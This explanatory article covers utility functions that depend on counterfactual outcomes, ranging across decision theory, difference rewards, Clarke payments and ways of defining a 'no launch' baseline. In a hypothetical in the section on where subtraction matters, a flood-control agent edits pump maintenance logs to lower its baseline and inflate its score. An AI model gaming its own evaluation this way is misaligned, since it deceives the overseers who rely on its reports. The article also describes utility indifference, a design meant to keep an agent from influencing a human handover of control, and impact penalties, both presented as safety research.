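# Utility functions that refer to counterfactual outcomes

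## Actual outcomes, counterfactual outcomes and utility

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. In most of decision theory, the study of how to choose well, that number depends only on what the chooser does and what then happens. Such a function is called a standard utility. A counterfactual utility also depends on at least one counterfactual outcome, meaning what would have happened had some stated condition been different. For example, a doctor might think that losing a patient is worse if another drug would have saved them. In the usual example from work on artificial agents, designers score an agent on the difference between the world in which they switch it on and the world in which they do not.

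### Utility and expected utility

In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses among actions, such as a person, a company or a computer program. An outcome is how things turn out, described in as much detail as matters to the agent. Agents rarely know which outcome an action will bring, so they need a way to rank actions, and the usual one is expected utility. An action's expected utility is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of the outcome's utility multiplied by its probability given that action. The action with the highest expected utility ranks first.

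The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. If she takes it, she stays dry but has to carry it, which has a utility of 5 whether or not it rains. If she leaves it, she gets wet if it rains (utility 0) and walks dry and unburdened if it does not (utility 10).

- Take the umbrella: 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5
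- Leave it at home: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4

So she should take it. The sizes of the numbers matter as well as their order. If the three outcomes were worth 4, 2 and 8, she would still rank them the same way, but taking the umbrella would now score 4 and leaving it 4.4, so she should leave it. It therefore makes sense to say how much better one outcome is than another. The zero point is arbitrary, because adding the same constant to every utility changes no choice.

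Most contemporary decision theorists treat utility in this sense as a measure of preference, selfish or otherwise, so it need not measure money or pleasure. For artificial agents, theorists usually imagine that a designer writes the utility function.

### Planning with counterfactuals and valuing them

To decide on the umbrella, the walker worked out how the walk would go without it, so she has already used an outcome that did not happen, as every planner does. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) describe the obvious procedure, which is to calculate the expected utility of each available action and pick the best. They add that this procedure is harder to state exactly than it looks, because a deterministic program will take exactly one action, and the procedure has to specify what "would happen" under the actions that the program will not take.

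Still, the rejected action doesn't affect the utility of the chosen one. Suppose the walker takes the umbrella. Her utility is 5 whether or not it rains, although without the umbrella it would have been 10 in fine weather and 0 in rain. This is because her utility function depends only on what she did and how it turned out.

Suppose she also tends to feel regret, and subtracts half of whatever she missed from the value of her outcome. On the rainy day she missed nothing, so she keeps her 5. On the fine day she missed out on 5 more, so the same dry, encumbered walk is worth only 2.5. Her plans have the same consequences as before, but the value of an outcome now depends on the outcome she passed up. A planner with a counterfactual utility therefore needs counterfactuals both to predict the outcome of each action and to score that outcome.

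In *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, Hajek raises a worry that can look like the same point. If we judge the action someone performed by its actual consequences, and the alternatives by the consequences they would have had, we may be judging them by different standards. This is a problem about comparing actions, and it arises even when the value of each action's consequences does not depend on the alternatives.

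People seem to have counterfactual preferences quite often. *Counterfactual Desirability* (Bradley and Stefánsson 2015) starts from two cases. In one, somebody chooses an exciting but risky job over a safe one and ends up unemployed. Unemployment is bad anyway, and it may be worse for a person who could have had the safe job. In the other, a hospital has one kidney and two patients with equal need and equal claims to it. One patient gets the kidney and the other dies. Bradley and Stefánsson suggest that most people would find this less bad if they learned that the hospital had held a fair lottery, because the patient who died would have lived had the draw gone the other way. The condition in a counterfactual utility can therefore be an action of the chooser's, as in the first case, or a random event, as in the second.

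The opposing view, which they call ethical actualism, holds that only the actual world matters, so once we know how desirable the actual events are, what could have happened makes no difference to how we should value the outcome. This view has respectable defenders, and using a standard utility function comes close to assuming it.

*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) distinguishes standard from counterfactual utilities with the example of a physician who chooses between a standard treatment (d = 0) and an experimental drug (d = 1). Here y₀ is what would happen to the patient under the standard treatment and y₁ is what would happen under the drug, with 1 for survival and 0 for death. A standard utility has the form u(d; y_d), so it depends on the decision and its result. A counterfactual utility has the form ũ(d; y₀, y₁), so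 it depends on the decision and both results, including that of the treatment not chosen. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, make the same distinction and call standard utilities "interventionist".

Suppose two patients both receive the experimental drug and die. The first would have survived on the standard treatment, while the second would have died on either treatment. A standard utility function assigns both cases the same value because the decision and the outcome are the same. A counterfactual utility function can assign the first case a lower value, and a physician who takes "do no harm" seriously may well prefer that.

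### The general form

All of these examples fit one pattern:

U = f(actual world, baseline world)

The baseline is the counterfactual course of events with which the agent, or its designer, compares the actual one. A standard utility is the special case in which f does not depend on its second argument. Bradley and Stefánsson build a theory on this idea by assigning a utility to each list of worlds, consisting of the actual world followed by the world that would have been actual under each of several suppositions. Ordinary decision theory assigns utilities to single worlds. With one supposition, the list is a pair. Pairs also have probabilities, so the agent needs a view on how likely it is that one world is actual and another would have been actual under the supposition. Expected utility is then calculated as in the umbrella example, with pairs in place of single outcomes.

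A toy example helps distinguish the different uses of f. A town is about to put an artificial agent in charge of its flood pumps and sluice gates. X is the launch event, which switches the agent on, and not-X is its failure to occur. The value of a world is the number of homes that stay dry through the winter. Without launch, the town's staff run the pumps by hand and 60 homes stay dry, so V0 = 60. With launch, the agent can choose between two plans, one that keeps 75 homes dry and one that keeps 90, so V1 is 75 or 90 depending on the plan. A standard utility would score the plans at 75 and 90.

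A designer could instead reward the agent only for the additional homes that result from its launch. The agent's score is then the difference utility V1 − V0, which is 15 for the 75-home plan and 30 for the 90-home plan. Subtracting V0 lowers both scores by 60, so the 90-home plan still scores higher.

Or the designer could penalise the difference. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, propose a utility of the form

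U = u − μR

where u is an ordinary goal, R measures how far the world departs from one in which nobody succeeded in turning the agent on, and μ sets how heavily that departure counts. The term μR is an impact penalty. They want a very capable system to pursue a simple goal without rearranging everything else on the way. For the flood agent, u might be the number of dry homes, while R tracked river levels downstream, the county's power consumption and the town's accounts. A careless designer who let R count dry homes and nothing else would get 15 and 30 again, this time with a minus sign in front.

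A third group of designs uses the counterfactual to fill in the details of the goal or to calculate a compensating term. For example, the agent's goal might be to protect whichever homes the town's engineers would have prioritized if nobody had launched it. The baseline world determines which homes count, and the score is the number of those homes that stay dry in the actual world. For the compensating term, suppose the staff may take back control during a storm. If they do, the term would give the agent the score it would have received had they left it in charge. An agent following the 90-home plan would get 90, however many homes end up dry. Designers call this utility indifference, and it is meant to ensure that the agent gains nothing by making the handover more or less likely. The stated condition here is the handover, so the baseline is the world in which the agent is running and the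 staff never take back control.

### Potential outcomes

Calculating a counterfactual utility requires the outcome that would follow from each available option. Statisticians call the list of these outcomes the potential outcomes. For the town, the options are to launch the agent or not, and the table of potential outcomes has a row for each plan the agent might follow if launched.

| Agent's plan, if launched | Homes dry with launch (X) | Homes dry without launch (not-X) |
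|---|---|---|
| 75-home plan | 75 | 60 |
| 90-home plan | 90 | 60 |

No one can observe the outcomes in both columns. If the town launches the agent, it can count the dry homes in the spring and find 75 or 90, but the 60 will always be an estimate. If it doesn't launch the agent, it can count the 60 dry homes but will never know for certain what the agent would have achieved.

*Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) defines the effect of a treatment on a single unit, such as a patient or a plot of land, as the difference between the unit's response under the treatment and its response under some alternative. The effect therefore depends on which alternative is chosen. We cannot observe this difference, because one unit cannot undergo both, and Holland named this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". If a ten-year-old spends the year on a new arithmetic programme, for example,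 we cannot observe the score she would have got on the old one. Even flicking a light switch shows us both outcomes only if we assume that the light was not going on and off by itself.

Holland describes two ways of coping with the missing number. Both rest on assumptions that no one can fully test, and neither recovers the number for this town in this winter. A scientist can assume that things are stable enough for one case to stand in for another. For example, the town might look up a past winter with similar rainfall and assume that the staff and the pumps would have done as well this time. A statistician can instead estimate an average effect by comparing many units that received the treatment with many that did not. That would mean finding many similar towns, some with the agent and some without.

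Average outcomes are enough to evaluate some counterfactual utilities but not others. Suppose that in a large, well-run trial half the patients die on the drug and half die without it. The drug may make no difference to anybody, or it may kill half of the patients, all of whom would otherwise have lived, and save the other half. The trial would look the same in either case. This does not matter for a standard utility, because, as Sarvet and Stensrud show, an ideal experiment supplies everything needed to choose the treatment with the highest expected utility. But if a utility counts a death caused as worse than a death not prevented, we generally also need to know how patients' outcomes with the drug are paired with their outcomes without it. The plain difference V1 − V0 is easier to evaluate because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, though this requires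 a good estimate of V0.

### Preferences over whole histories

A utility function can depend on past events as well as the final state of the world without being counterfactual, because it still depends only on what actually happened. Many sensible preferences are like this. The town might want an agent that keeps homes dry and never opens the sluice gates at night, or one that acts only after the council has approved its plan. A designer who awards points at every time step and adds them up has also defined a utility function over the whole history.

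Before-and-after comparisons are the easiest to confuse with counterfactual ones. Suppose 80 homes stayed dry last winter, which was mild. This winter is far worse, and the agent keeps 90 homes dry, when only 60 would have stayed dry if it had not been launched. A designer who rewards improvement on last year will credit the agent with 10 homes, while one who rewards the difference that launch makes will credit it with 30. The town has a record of the 80 but not of the 60, because the winter without the agent never happened.

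In a harder case, two towns had the same floods, and in both the agent ran the defences, 90 homes stayed dry and the old hand pumps went unused. The pumps in the first town were sound, so without the agent the staff would have kept 60 homes dry. In the second town they had rusted through, and the staff would have kept 20 dry. A difference utility gives 30 in the first town and 70 in the second, although the floods and everything anyone did about them were the same.

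A utility function over histories could take rust into account, because rust is an actual fact. But getting from the state of the pumps to 30 or 70 requires working out what the staff would have done with them, so the calculation still depends on a counterfactual. Bradley and Stefánsson make a similar objection to the philosopher John Broome, who would handle the kidney case by including fairness in the description of the outcome. In their view, labelling one outcome "fair" and the other "unfair" is not enough, because it doesn't explain what makes the outcome fair. Their own explanation is that the other patient would have had the kidney if the draw had gone the other way.

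## Rewarding the difference that launch makes

In the flood example, subtracting V0 left the 90-home plan ahead. More generally, an agent that maximises the difference V1 − V0 will usually act as it would if it maximised V1 alone. One of the exceptions, dividing credit among many agents, is the main practical use of difference scores.

### Why the baseline drops out

Suppose the 60, 75 and 90 dry homes in the flood example are averages over two equally likely winters, one mild and one severe.

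| | Mild winter | Severe winter | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No launch (V0) | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| 75-home plan (V1) | 85 | 65 | 75 |
| 90-home plan (V1) | 95 | 85 | 90 |
| 75-home plan (V1 − V0) | 5 | 25 | 15 |
| 90-home plan (V1 − V0) | 15 | 45 | 30 |

The 90-home plan leads by 15 homes on either score. In general, for any plan a,

E[V1(a) − V0] = E[V1(a)] − E[V0]

where E means the expected value. This holds even though V0 and V1 both fall in a severe winter. The last term does not depend on a, so whichever plan has the highest expected difference also has the highest expected V1.

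The agent can choose correctly without a good estimate of V0. If it wrongly believed that the staff would keep only 20 homes dry on average, it would score the plans at 55 and 70 and still choose the second.

The subtraction therefore adds no restraint. Suppose a third plan keeps 95 homes dry by sending the river over a neighbouring village's fields. If the value function counts only the town's homes, this plan scores 95 on V1 and 35 on the difference, and the agent chooses it whether it maximises V1 or the difference. A designer who wants to protect the fields has to include them in the value function, and then an agent that maximised V1 would protect them too.

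### Where the subtraction matters

The result depends on the agent maximising the average difference, and it can fail if the designer first applies a curved function to that difference. Suppose the staff would keep 60 homes dry in any weather without the agent. A steady plan keeps 76 dry for certain, while a gamble keeps 60 or 96 dry with equal probability. An agent that maximises the expected square root of V1 prefers the gamble, by 8.77 to 8.72. An agent that maximises the expected square root of V1 − V0 prefers the steady plan, by 4 to 3. The preferences differ because the square root curves most sharply near zero, and subtracting V0 moves the values closer to zero. Impact penalties are also non-linear, since they typically count departures from the baseline in both directions.

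The result also fails if the agent can influence the estimate of the baseline. Say the town's engineers estimate V0 from the maintenance logs of the hand pumps, and the agent can edit the logs. If it makes the pumps look broken, the estimate falls from 60 to 20. The 75-home plan then scores 55, whereas the 90-home plan with unedited logs scores 30. If the agent has time to edit the logs or carry out the better plan, but not both, it will edit the logs. Merely learning about the pumps does no harm, because an inspection may raise or lower the agent's estimate, but the agent expects no change on average.

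Deciding whether to launch the agent at all also requires the baseline. If 55 homes would stay dry with the agent and 60 without it, the difference is −5, so the town should leave it switched off. Or suppose a company has one agent to offer and two towns want it. The agent would raise the number of dry homes from 60 to 90 in the first town and from 20 to 70 in the second. It does more good in the second town, even though the first would end up with more dry homes, because launching it in the second leaves 130 homes dry across both towns rather than 110. The baseline also has to account for anyone else who would launch a similar agent if this one were not launched.

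### Sharing credit among many agents

*Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2011) considers networks in which a separate learning agent controls each router. The designer wants a high "world utility", G, meaning a low total cost for all the traffic, but has to give each agent its own "private utility" to maximise. If each agent looks for the lowest-cost path for its own traffic, the total cost can be high.

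They illustrate this with a road network. Six drivers travel between two towns by two routes, three on each, and each trip costs 83. Someone then builds a link road between the routes. The drivers settle with two on each old route and two using the link, and none can do better by switching alone. Every trip now costs 92, so the new road has made everyone worse off, an effect known as Braess' paradox.

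Wolpert and Tumer's remedy is to score each agent on G minus the value G would have if that agent's contribution were zero. They call this the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film, and researchers now usually call rewards of this kind difference rewards. In the road example, the six trips cost 552 in total. If we delete the trip of one driver on the link road and leave everyone else where they are, the remaining five cost 399, so her charge is 153. If she switched to an old route, her own trip would cost 93 instead of 92, so a selfish driver stays on the link. But the total would fall to 524 and her charge to 125, so a driver who wants to minimise that charge will switch. Her charge and the total both fall by 28 because the 399 is the same whatever she does.

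Wolpert and Tumer prove this in general. The subtracted term does not depend on the agent's own choice, so a change in that choice raises its private utility exactly when it raises G. They call such a system "factored". In *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, Tumer and Wolpert extend this to every utility equal to G minus a function of only the other agents' choices.

A system is also factored if every agent receives G as its reward, but subtracting makes learning easier. With a hundred agents, most of the variation in G has nothing to do with any one of them, and the subtraction removes much of this noise. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* tested both rewards on a simulated bar, where each agent chooses which night to attend. Both eventually led to the best attendance pattern, but the shared reward took 1,250 weeks in one version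 of the problem, five times as long as the difference reward, and 6,500 weeks in another, more than 30 times as long. In the routing simulations, Wolpert and Tumer found that costs per packet were up to 32% higher with shortest-path routing than with agents that learned from estimated difference rewards.

The comparison is well defined here because we calculate it from a record. Wolpert and Tumer call the removal "fictional" because the resulting history may be one that could not have happened. We deleted a driver and added up the remaining costs without asking whether the other five would have chosen different routes. Any fixed baseline preserves the agents' incentives, so the baseline doesn't need to be realistic for this purpose.

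If we deleted only the agent's commands from the record of the winter, the pumps would stand idle while the staff sat at home. For its launch decision, the town instead needs V0 to be the winter in which the staff run the pumps by hand.

### The Clarke payment

Economists use the same subtraction in mechanism design, the study of rules that lead self-interested people to good collective decisions. Suppose a town is deciding where to put a new pump for three households. Anna values the northern site at £30 and the southern one at nothing. Ben and Cara value only the southern site, at £20 and £5. The town asks each household for its valuations and picks the site with the higher total, which is the northern one, by £30 to £25.

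The town then charges each household the value that the others lose because of its presence. This is called the Clarke payment, after the economist Edward Clarke. Without Anna, the town would have picked the southern site, which is worth £25 to Ben and Cara together. They get nothing from the northern site, so Anna pays £25. Ben and Cara pay nothing, because the town would still have picked the northern site if either one of them had been absent.

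Anna is left with £5, which is the total value with her (£30) minus the total without her (£25). Her payoff is always her own value for the chosen site, plus the others' reported values for it, minus an amount that depends only on the others' reports. She cannot affect that amount, so she does best when the town picks the site with the highest total, and she can ensure this by reporting honestly. The comparison is again easy to define, because the town only has to repeat the sum without her report, rather than imagine how things would have been if she had never lived there.

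This argument covers one household at a time. If Ben and Cara each falsely claim that the southern site is worth £40 to them, it wins by £80 to £30. It would still win by £40 to £30 if just one of them were left out, so neither pays anything.

### Recent uses with language models

Researchers have recently begun using difference rewards to train teams of language models. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) covers methods that remove or replace one agent's contribution. It also covers SCAR, a 2025 method based on Shapley values. A participant's Shapley value is the average of what it adds over every order in which the participants might have joined.

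Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, trained pairs of models on mathematics problems. One model, the Thinker, writes out reasoning that the other, the Solver, uses to produce an answer. The Thinker's reward is based on the pair's score minus the Solver's score when it works alone, so a Thinker that contributes nothing gets no credit. In the main comparison, all four models scored between 1 and 2.2 percentage points higher on MATH500, a standard test, with this reward than with a shared one. Results on other tests were mixed, and on one a model scored 45% with the difference reward and 57.5% with the shared one. The method also used more computation, and it has no equivalent baseline for the Solver, because without the Solver there is no answer to score.

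In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) replace a single message instead of removing an agent. They restore the conversation to the point just before the message, insert an alternative and let the team finish. If the transcript records everything that affects what happens next, the only error is sampling noise. With four reruns per alternative, the rankings correlated at 0.69 with a more thorough reference, compared with 0.29 for a model trained to predict the values. They also show that removing an agent shifts the credit for all of its possible messages by the same amount, which leaves the best message unchanged but distorts comparisons between agents. A related method, in *Same Luck, Different Choice* (2026), also holds the random noise fixed across the actual and counterfactual runs, much as the town might test both flood plans against the same simulated storm.

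These methods depend on being able to rerun the counterfactual. Chen and colleagues offer no guarantee when a hidden part of the world affects what follows and nobody can restore it to its earlier state, as with a real winter.

### The desire to make a difference

People often say they want to make a difference, especially when they give to charity. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) ask whether this amounts to wanting the world to be better. They define a purely benevolent agent as one who prefers A to B exactly when A is better. An agent with difference-making preferences prefers A to B exactly when, and because, she makes a bigger positive difference with A.

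"Making a difference" could mean directly causing something good. In one of their examples, Jacinta jumps into a pond to rescue a child before Abdullah, who would do it better, has the chance. This is plainly not pure benevolence, so they concentrate on another meaning, in which the difference an action makes is how much better the outcome is than if the agent had done nothing. In this sense, Jacinta does worse by jumping in than by leaving the rescue to Abdullah.

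Difference-making preferences can still favour a worse world. Suppose Jon can help after a landslide. If it is severe, he saves six people and 14 still die. If it is mild, he saves two and one dies. If he always prefers making a bigger difference, he will hope for a severe landslide. This preference is ugly, but it doesn't lead him to act badly. V0 differs between the two landslides, but Jon's actions after either one don't change it, so he helps in both cases. If he could control the severity, the additional deaths would count against the difference he made.

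Greaves and colleagues accept that maximising the *expected* difference avoids the more serious problems they describe. Those problems arise when an agent is averse to risk in the difference it makes, meaning it prefers a guaranteed difference to a gamble with the same average. Many donors seem to feel this way. They split their money between two charities to reduce the chance of achieving nothing, even when giving everything to one would do more good on average.

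To see what goes wrong, suppose a flood-control agent controls one gate above a row of cottages, and a storm is equally likely to come from the west or the east. The baseline is to leave the gate shut.

| Dry cottages | Western storm | Eastern storm |
|---|---|---|
| Gate shut (baseline) | 0 | 10 |
| Gate open | 11 | 1 |
| Difference | +11 | −9 |

Opening the gate makes an average difference of +1. But if the agent counts losses double, it scores the differences as +11 and −18, which average −3.5. Leaving the gate shut scores 0, so the agent refuses to open it.

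Yet if all we care about is the number of dry cottages, opening the gate is clearly better. It gives equal chances of 1 and 11 dry cottages, while leaving it shut gives equal chances of 0 and 10. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. Opening the gate dominates because it is more likely to keep at least 1 cottage dry, more likely to keep 11 dry, and equally likely to reach every number in between. Any standard utility function that increases with the number of dry cottages gives opening the gate a higher expected utility, however risk-averse the function is, because 11 is better than 10 and 1 is better than 0. Greaves and colleagues use a similar example to show that every agent that is risk-averse about the difference it makes, and whose preferences are continuous, will sometimes choose a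 stochastically dominated option.

Groups of such agents can do even worse. Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe project and a risky one. The safe project saves two lives but does harm equivalent to losing half a life. The risky project saves either nobody or four people, with equal probability. The risky projects are linked so that if both agents choose them, exactly one succeeds. Each agent would save two lives on average with the risky project and the equivalent of 1.5 with the safe one, but an agent that is sufficiently averse to risk in the difference it makes will choose the safe one. If both do so, they save the equivalent of three lives, when they could have saved four for certain by both taking the risk.

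Neither of them is mistaken about the facts or about the other. Greaves and colleagues call this collective defeat. In its strong form, the agents agree on all the probabilities, yet every stable combination of choices leads to a worse outcome, in every possible state, than some other combination available to them. This cannot happen to agents that all maximise the expected value of the same utility function. Rio and Renzo could also avoid it by being averse to risk in the difference they make together, but then it's unclear why they should consider the difference made by only the two of them rather than by everyone.

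Collective defeat also arises when agents dislike unknown probabilities. Suppose one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture. One agent bets on red and the other on black. A winning bet saves 10 lives on the first urn and 11 on the second. If both bet on the same urn, exactly one wins, so together they are certain to save 11 lives by choosing the second urn and only 10 by choosing the first. But agents who dislike uncertainty about their own odds may both choose the first.

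### Objections and defences

Greaves and colleagues conclude that these preferences cannot express pure benevolence, but they leave open whether other moral considerations might support them.

One such consideration is responsibility. In the eastern storm, an agent that opens the gate floods at least nine cottages that would otherwise have stayed dry, and many people think it is worse to cause harm than to fail to prevent it. Stochastic dominance depends only on the probability of each total, so it ignores what would have happened in the same storm if the gate had stayed shut. The objection is therefore strong against someone who cares only about totals, but much weaker against someone like the physician who wants to "do no harm", because that physician already rejects the assumption that only totals matter.

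Another defence is practical: we often know much more about what our actions add than about how good the world will be overall. A donor can roughly estimate how many children some bed nets will protect, but has no idea of the total value of the future. So it may be sensible to focus on the difference and be cautious about it. This defence works best when the effects of the action have little to do with how things would have gone anyway. At the flood gate the two are closely connected, but an agent that looks only at differences ignores the fact that opening the gate helps in exactly the storm in which all the cottages would otherwise have flooded.

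Greaves and colleagues suspect that many people are really looking for meaning in their own lives. A donor who spends a lot to prevent a disaster that was never going to happen may feel that her sacrifice was wasted. They find this understandable but doubt that it is coherent for someone who seeks meaning through benevolence, since the preference works against benevolence.

The most awkward problem for an agent's designer is how much the agent's choices depend on the baseline. Suppose the cottages' gate is normally open, so the designer takes the open gate as the baseline. Closing it now makes a difference of −11 in the western storm and +9 in the eastern one. With losses counting double, these average −6.5, so the agent that refused to open the gate now refuses to close it, although only the baseline has changed. Even an action that just swapped the shut gate's results between the two storms,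 leaving 10 cottages dry in the western storm and none in the eastern one, would score −5 with the shut gate as the baseline.

Most consequential actions turn out better in some circumstances and worse in others, so an agent like this strongly favors whatever its designer has defined as doing nothing. Regret theory avoids a fixed default by comparing each option with the alternatives the agent rejected. Greaves and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that "doing nothing" has a clear meaning. They note that if it doesn't, preferences that depend on this baseline are already problematic.

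## What "if it had not been launched" can mean

To decide whether to launch its flood agent, the town needs to know V0, the value of a winter in which the agent stays off. But some of the reasons a launch might not happen also affect the winter. If the town didn't launch because it had run out of money, its pumps are probably in bad repair too. Anyone who calculates V0 has to decide how much else should change along with the launch. The usual methods are to condition on the news that no launch occurred, to switch the launch off in a causal model, or to look for the possible world without a launch that differs least from the actual one. These methods can give very different values for V0.

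### Conditioning

Suppose the town is equally likely to be in good times or bad times. In good times it can afford to maintain its pumps, and it launches the agent with probability 0.9. In bad times it launches the agent with probability 0.1. To keep the numbers small, we count dry streets instead of dry homes.

| | Good times | Bad times |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of launch | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Dry streets without launch | 10 | 2 |
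| Dry streets with launch | 11 | 3 |

Conditioning treats the lack of a launch as evidence. The probability of B given A is the probability that both are true divided by the probability of A. The baseline is the average value of the worlds without a launch, weighted by their probabilities given not-X. Nine out of ten launches happen in good times, and nine out of ten failures to launch happen in bad times, so

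E[V | X] = 0.9 × 11 + 0.1 × 3 = 10.2

E[V | not-X] = 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8

The difference is 7.4 streets, although the agent only ever keeps one additional street dry. The other 6.4 come from the times.

This would be useful to an insurer who knew only whether a town had launched its agent, but it is a bad guide to deciding whether to launch. If a launch costs as much as three flooded streets, a town that relied on the 7.4 would launch and lose the equivalent of two flooded streets on each launch, because launching does not improve the times.

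Soares and Fallenstein show how someone could exploit an agent that reasons like this. An investing agent faces a possible scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the agent perfectly. She sends it a letter asking for $100 million, but only if either there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent won't pay. Once the agent has the letter, refusing would prove that there is a scandal, so an agent that conditions on its own action prefers to pay, even though paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal.

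### Intervention

A causal model is a set of variables with arrows from causes to effects, and a rule that gives each variable's value, or its probabilities, from its direct causes. In the town's model, the times affect the launch, and both affect the number of dry streets. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a way of changing one variable in such a model. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes it as cutting the variable off from its causes, setting its value by hand and working out the effects. The paper applies this to an agent's action, but it works equally well for a launch.

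Pearl writes do(not-X) for setting the launch to "off". With the arrow from the times to the launch gone, the launch tells us nothing about the times, so good and bad times stay equally likely:

E[V | do(X)] = 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × 3 = 7

E[V | do(not-X)] = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6

The difference is 1, which is what the agent really adds.

The baseline of 6 is an average over good and bad times. We usually have some evidence about a particular case, and Pearl's method uses it in three steps to work out what would have happened.

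1. Abduction: update the probabilities of the background conditions on everything we have observed.
2. Action: set the launch to "off" and cut it off from its causes, but keep the updated background.
3. Prediction: work out the value that follows.

Suppose we know only that the town launched. Abduction raises the probability of good times to 0.9. We then remove the launch and get a baseline of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2. If we also know that 11 streets stayed dry, the times must have been good, so the baseline is 10.

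The same table gives average baselines of 2.8, 6 and 9.2. The last two imply that a launch makes the same difference, but only because the agent adds one street in good and bad times alike. If it added nothing in good times and two streets in bad times, a launch would on average add one street, but the launches that actually happened would have added only 0.2, since most came in good times.

All of this assumes that the model's arrows are right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Counterfactuals*, Pearl treats the model's rules as the basic mechanisms of the system. A designer therefore needs to know how the town works as well as which events tend to occur together.

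### The nearest possible world

Philosophers usually start from possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have been. Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis both held, roughly, that "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true when C happens in the worlds most similar to the actual one where A happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) expresses this with a selection function f(w, A), which picks out those worlds for any starting world w. Stalnaker's function picks at most one world, while Lewis allowed ties. V0 is then the value of the most similar world without a launch.

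Whether a counterfactual is true depends on what counts as similar, and our everyday sense of similarity gives the wrong results. The philosopher Kit Fine pointed this out with the sentence "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust." This may well be true. But a world in which Nixon pressed the button and the wire failed would be far more like ours than one in which the missiles were launched, so judging by everyday similarity would make the sentence false.

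Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, answered by working backwards from the counterfactuals we accept to the kind of similarity that would make them true. He imagined a world with deterministic laws, a button in perfect working order and a Nixon who doesn't press it. He then compared four kinds of world in which Nixon does:

- A few extra neurons fire in Nixon's brain just before the moment, against the laws of the original world. He presses the button, everything then follows those laws, and the missiles fly.
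- Nothing breaks the laws. Because they are deterministic, the whole past has to be different.
- The neurons fire and Nixon presses the button, but a second small miracle stops the signal in the wire. There is no war, though he leaves fingerprints and a tape recorder picks up the click.
- After he presses it, a vast miracle stops the signal and also removes every trace, down to the light waves leaving the window. The future is exactly as it would have been.

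We want the first kind to count as nearest, which led Lewis to four priorities, in order:

1. Avoid big, widespread violations of law.
2. Make the region of space and time that matches the actual world perfectly as large as possible.
3. Avoid even small, local violations of law.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate similarity, even in matters we care about a great deal.

The priorities treat past and future alike. Lewis thought the past stays the same and the future changes because one small miracle can make two worlds diverge, while making them converge again takes a huge number of miracles to remove all the traces.

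*Counterfactuals and temporal direction* explains the reason for allowing miracles. If determinism is true, any world that obeys our laws and differs from ours at one moment also differs from it at every earlier moment. Without miracles, a different launch decision today would require differences as far back as the Bronze Age and earlier.

### Backtracking

Lewis's priorities normally rule out backtracking, or reasoning from a change in the present to a change in its causes. He borrows an example in which Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday. Jack is still furious, so if Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. A backtracking argument reaches the opposite conclusion. Jim is too proud to ask for help after a quarrel, so if he asked, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help.

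Both arguments can sound convincing. Lewis thought counterfactuals were vague, and that a speaker who offers a backtracking argument can shift the conversation to a reading on which the argument works. But we soon go back to our usual assumption that the past would have been the same. He added that counterfactuals would be useless if backtracking were unlimited, because we know far too little to work out which ones are true.

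For the town, the backtracking argument is "if it hadn't launched, times would have to have been bad." Conditioning includes this inference. On Lewis's standard reading, if a town that launched in good times had not launched, times would still have been good, and perhaps the clerk's hand would have missed the switch. The baseline is then 10, the same as Pearl's three steps give when we know that times were good. Ruling out backtracking has much the same effect as cutting the arrows into the launch.

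The two methods can disagree about chance events after the launch. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone turns down a bet on heads and the coin then lands heads. It seems right to tell them, "If you had bet, you would have won." A causal model gives the same result, because betting has no effect on the coin. Lewis's priorities may not, because the toss comes after the two worlds diverge. By then the worlds match only approximately, and he gives approximate match little or no weight. Lewis knew of cases that seemed to go each way and said he would like to know why.

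Suppose that lightning strikes the town three months after the launch and burns down the shed where the staff keep the hand pumps. A causal model that treats lightning as independent of the launch includes the same strike in the winter without the agent, but Lewis's priorities don't guarantee that the strike would still happen.

Both methods also need a definite description of the change. In another case from the encyclopedia, a light is on when two switches are both up or both down. Both are currently up. Most people agree that the light would be off if one switch or the other were down. They are less willing to say it would be off if the switches were *not both up*, since they might both be down. If the agent needs two officials to turn their keys, "no launch" is ambiguous in the same way, and the designer has to specify which key stays unturned.

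### The noisy wire

Armstrong and Levinstein define their baseline by conditioning. They mention in a footnote that a causal reading might be better, but set it aside for simplicity. This is fairly safe because of how they arrange the launch. The signal that switches the agent on travels along a wire through something noisy, such as an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. X is the event that the signal gets through, and not-X is the event that the gas blocks it.

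The gas randomizes whether the launch happens, much as a coin toss randomizes which treatment a patient gets in a trial. Suppose the town sends the signal in good and bad times alike, and the gas blocks one signal in a thousand in either case. Whether a signal is blocked is then independent of the times, so conditioning gives 7 with launch and 6 without, the same values as intervention. The rarity of failures doesn't matter, because a probability conditional on failure depends only on the proportions among the failures. The designers can therefore have a launch that almost always works and still have a well-defined baseline.

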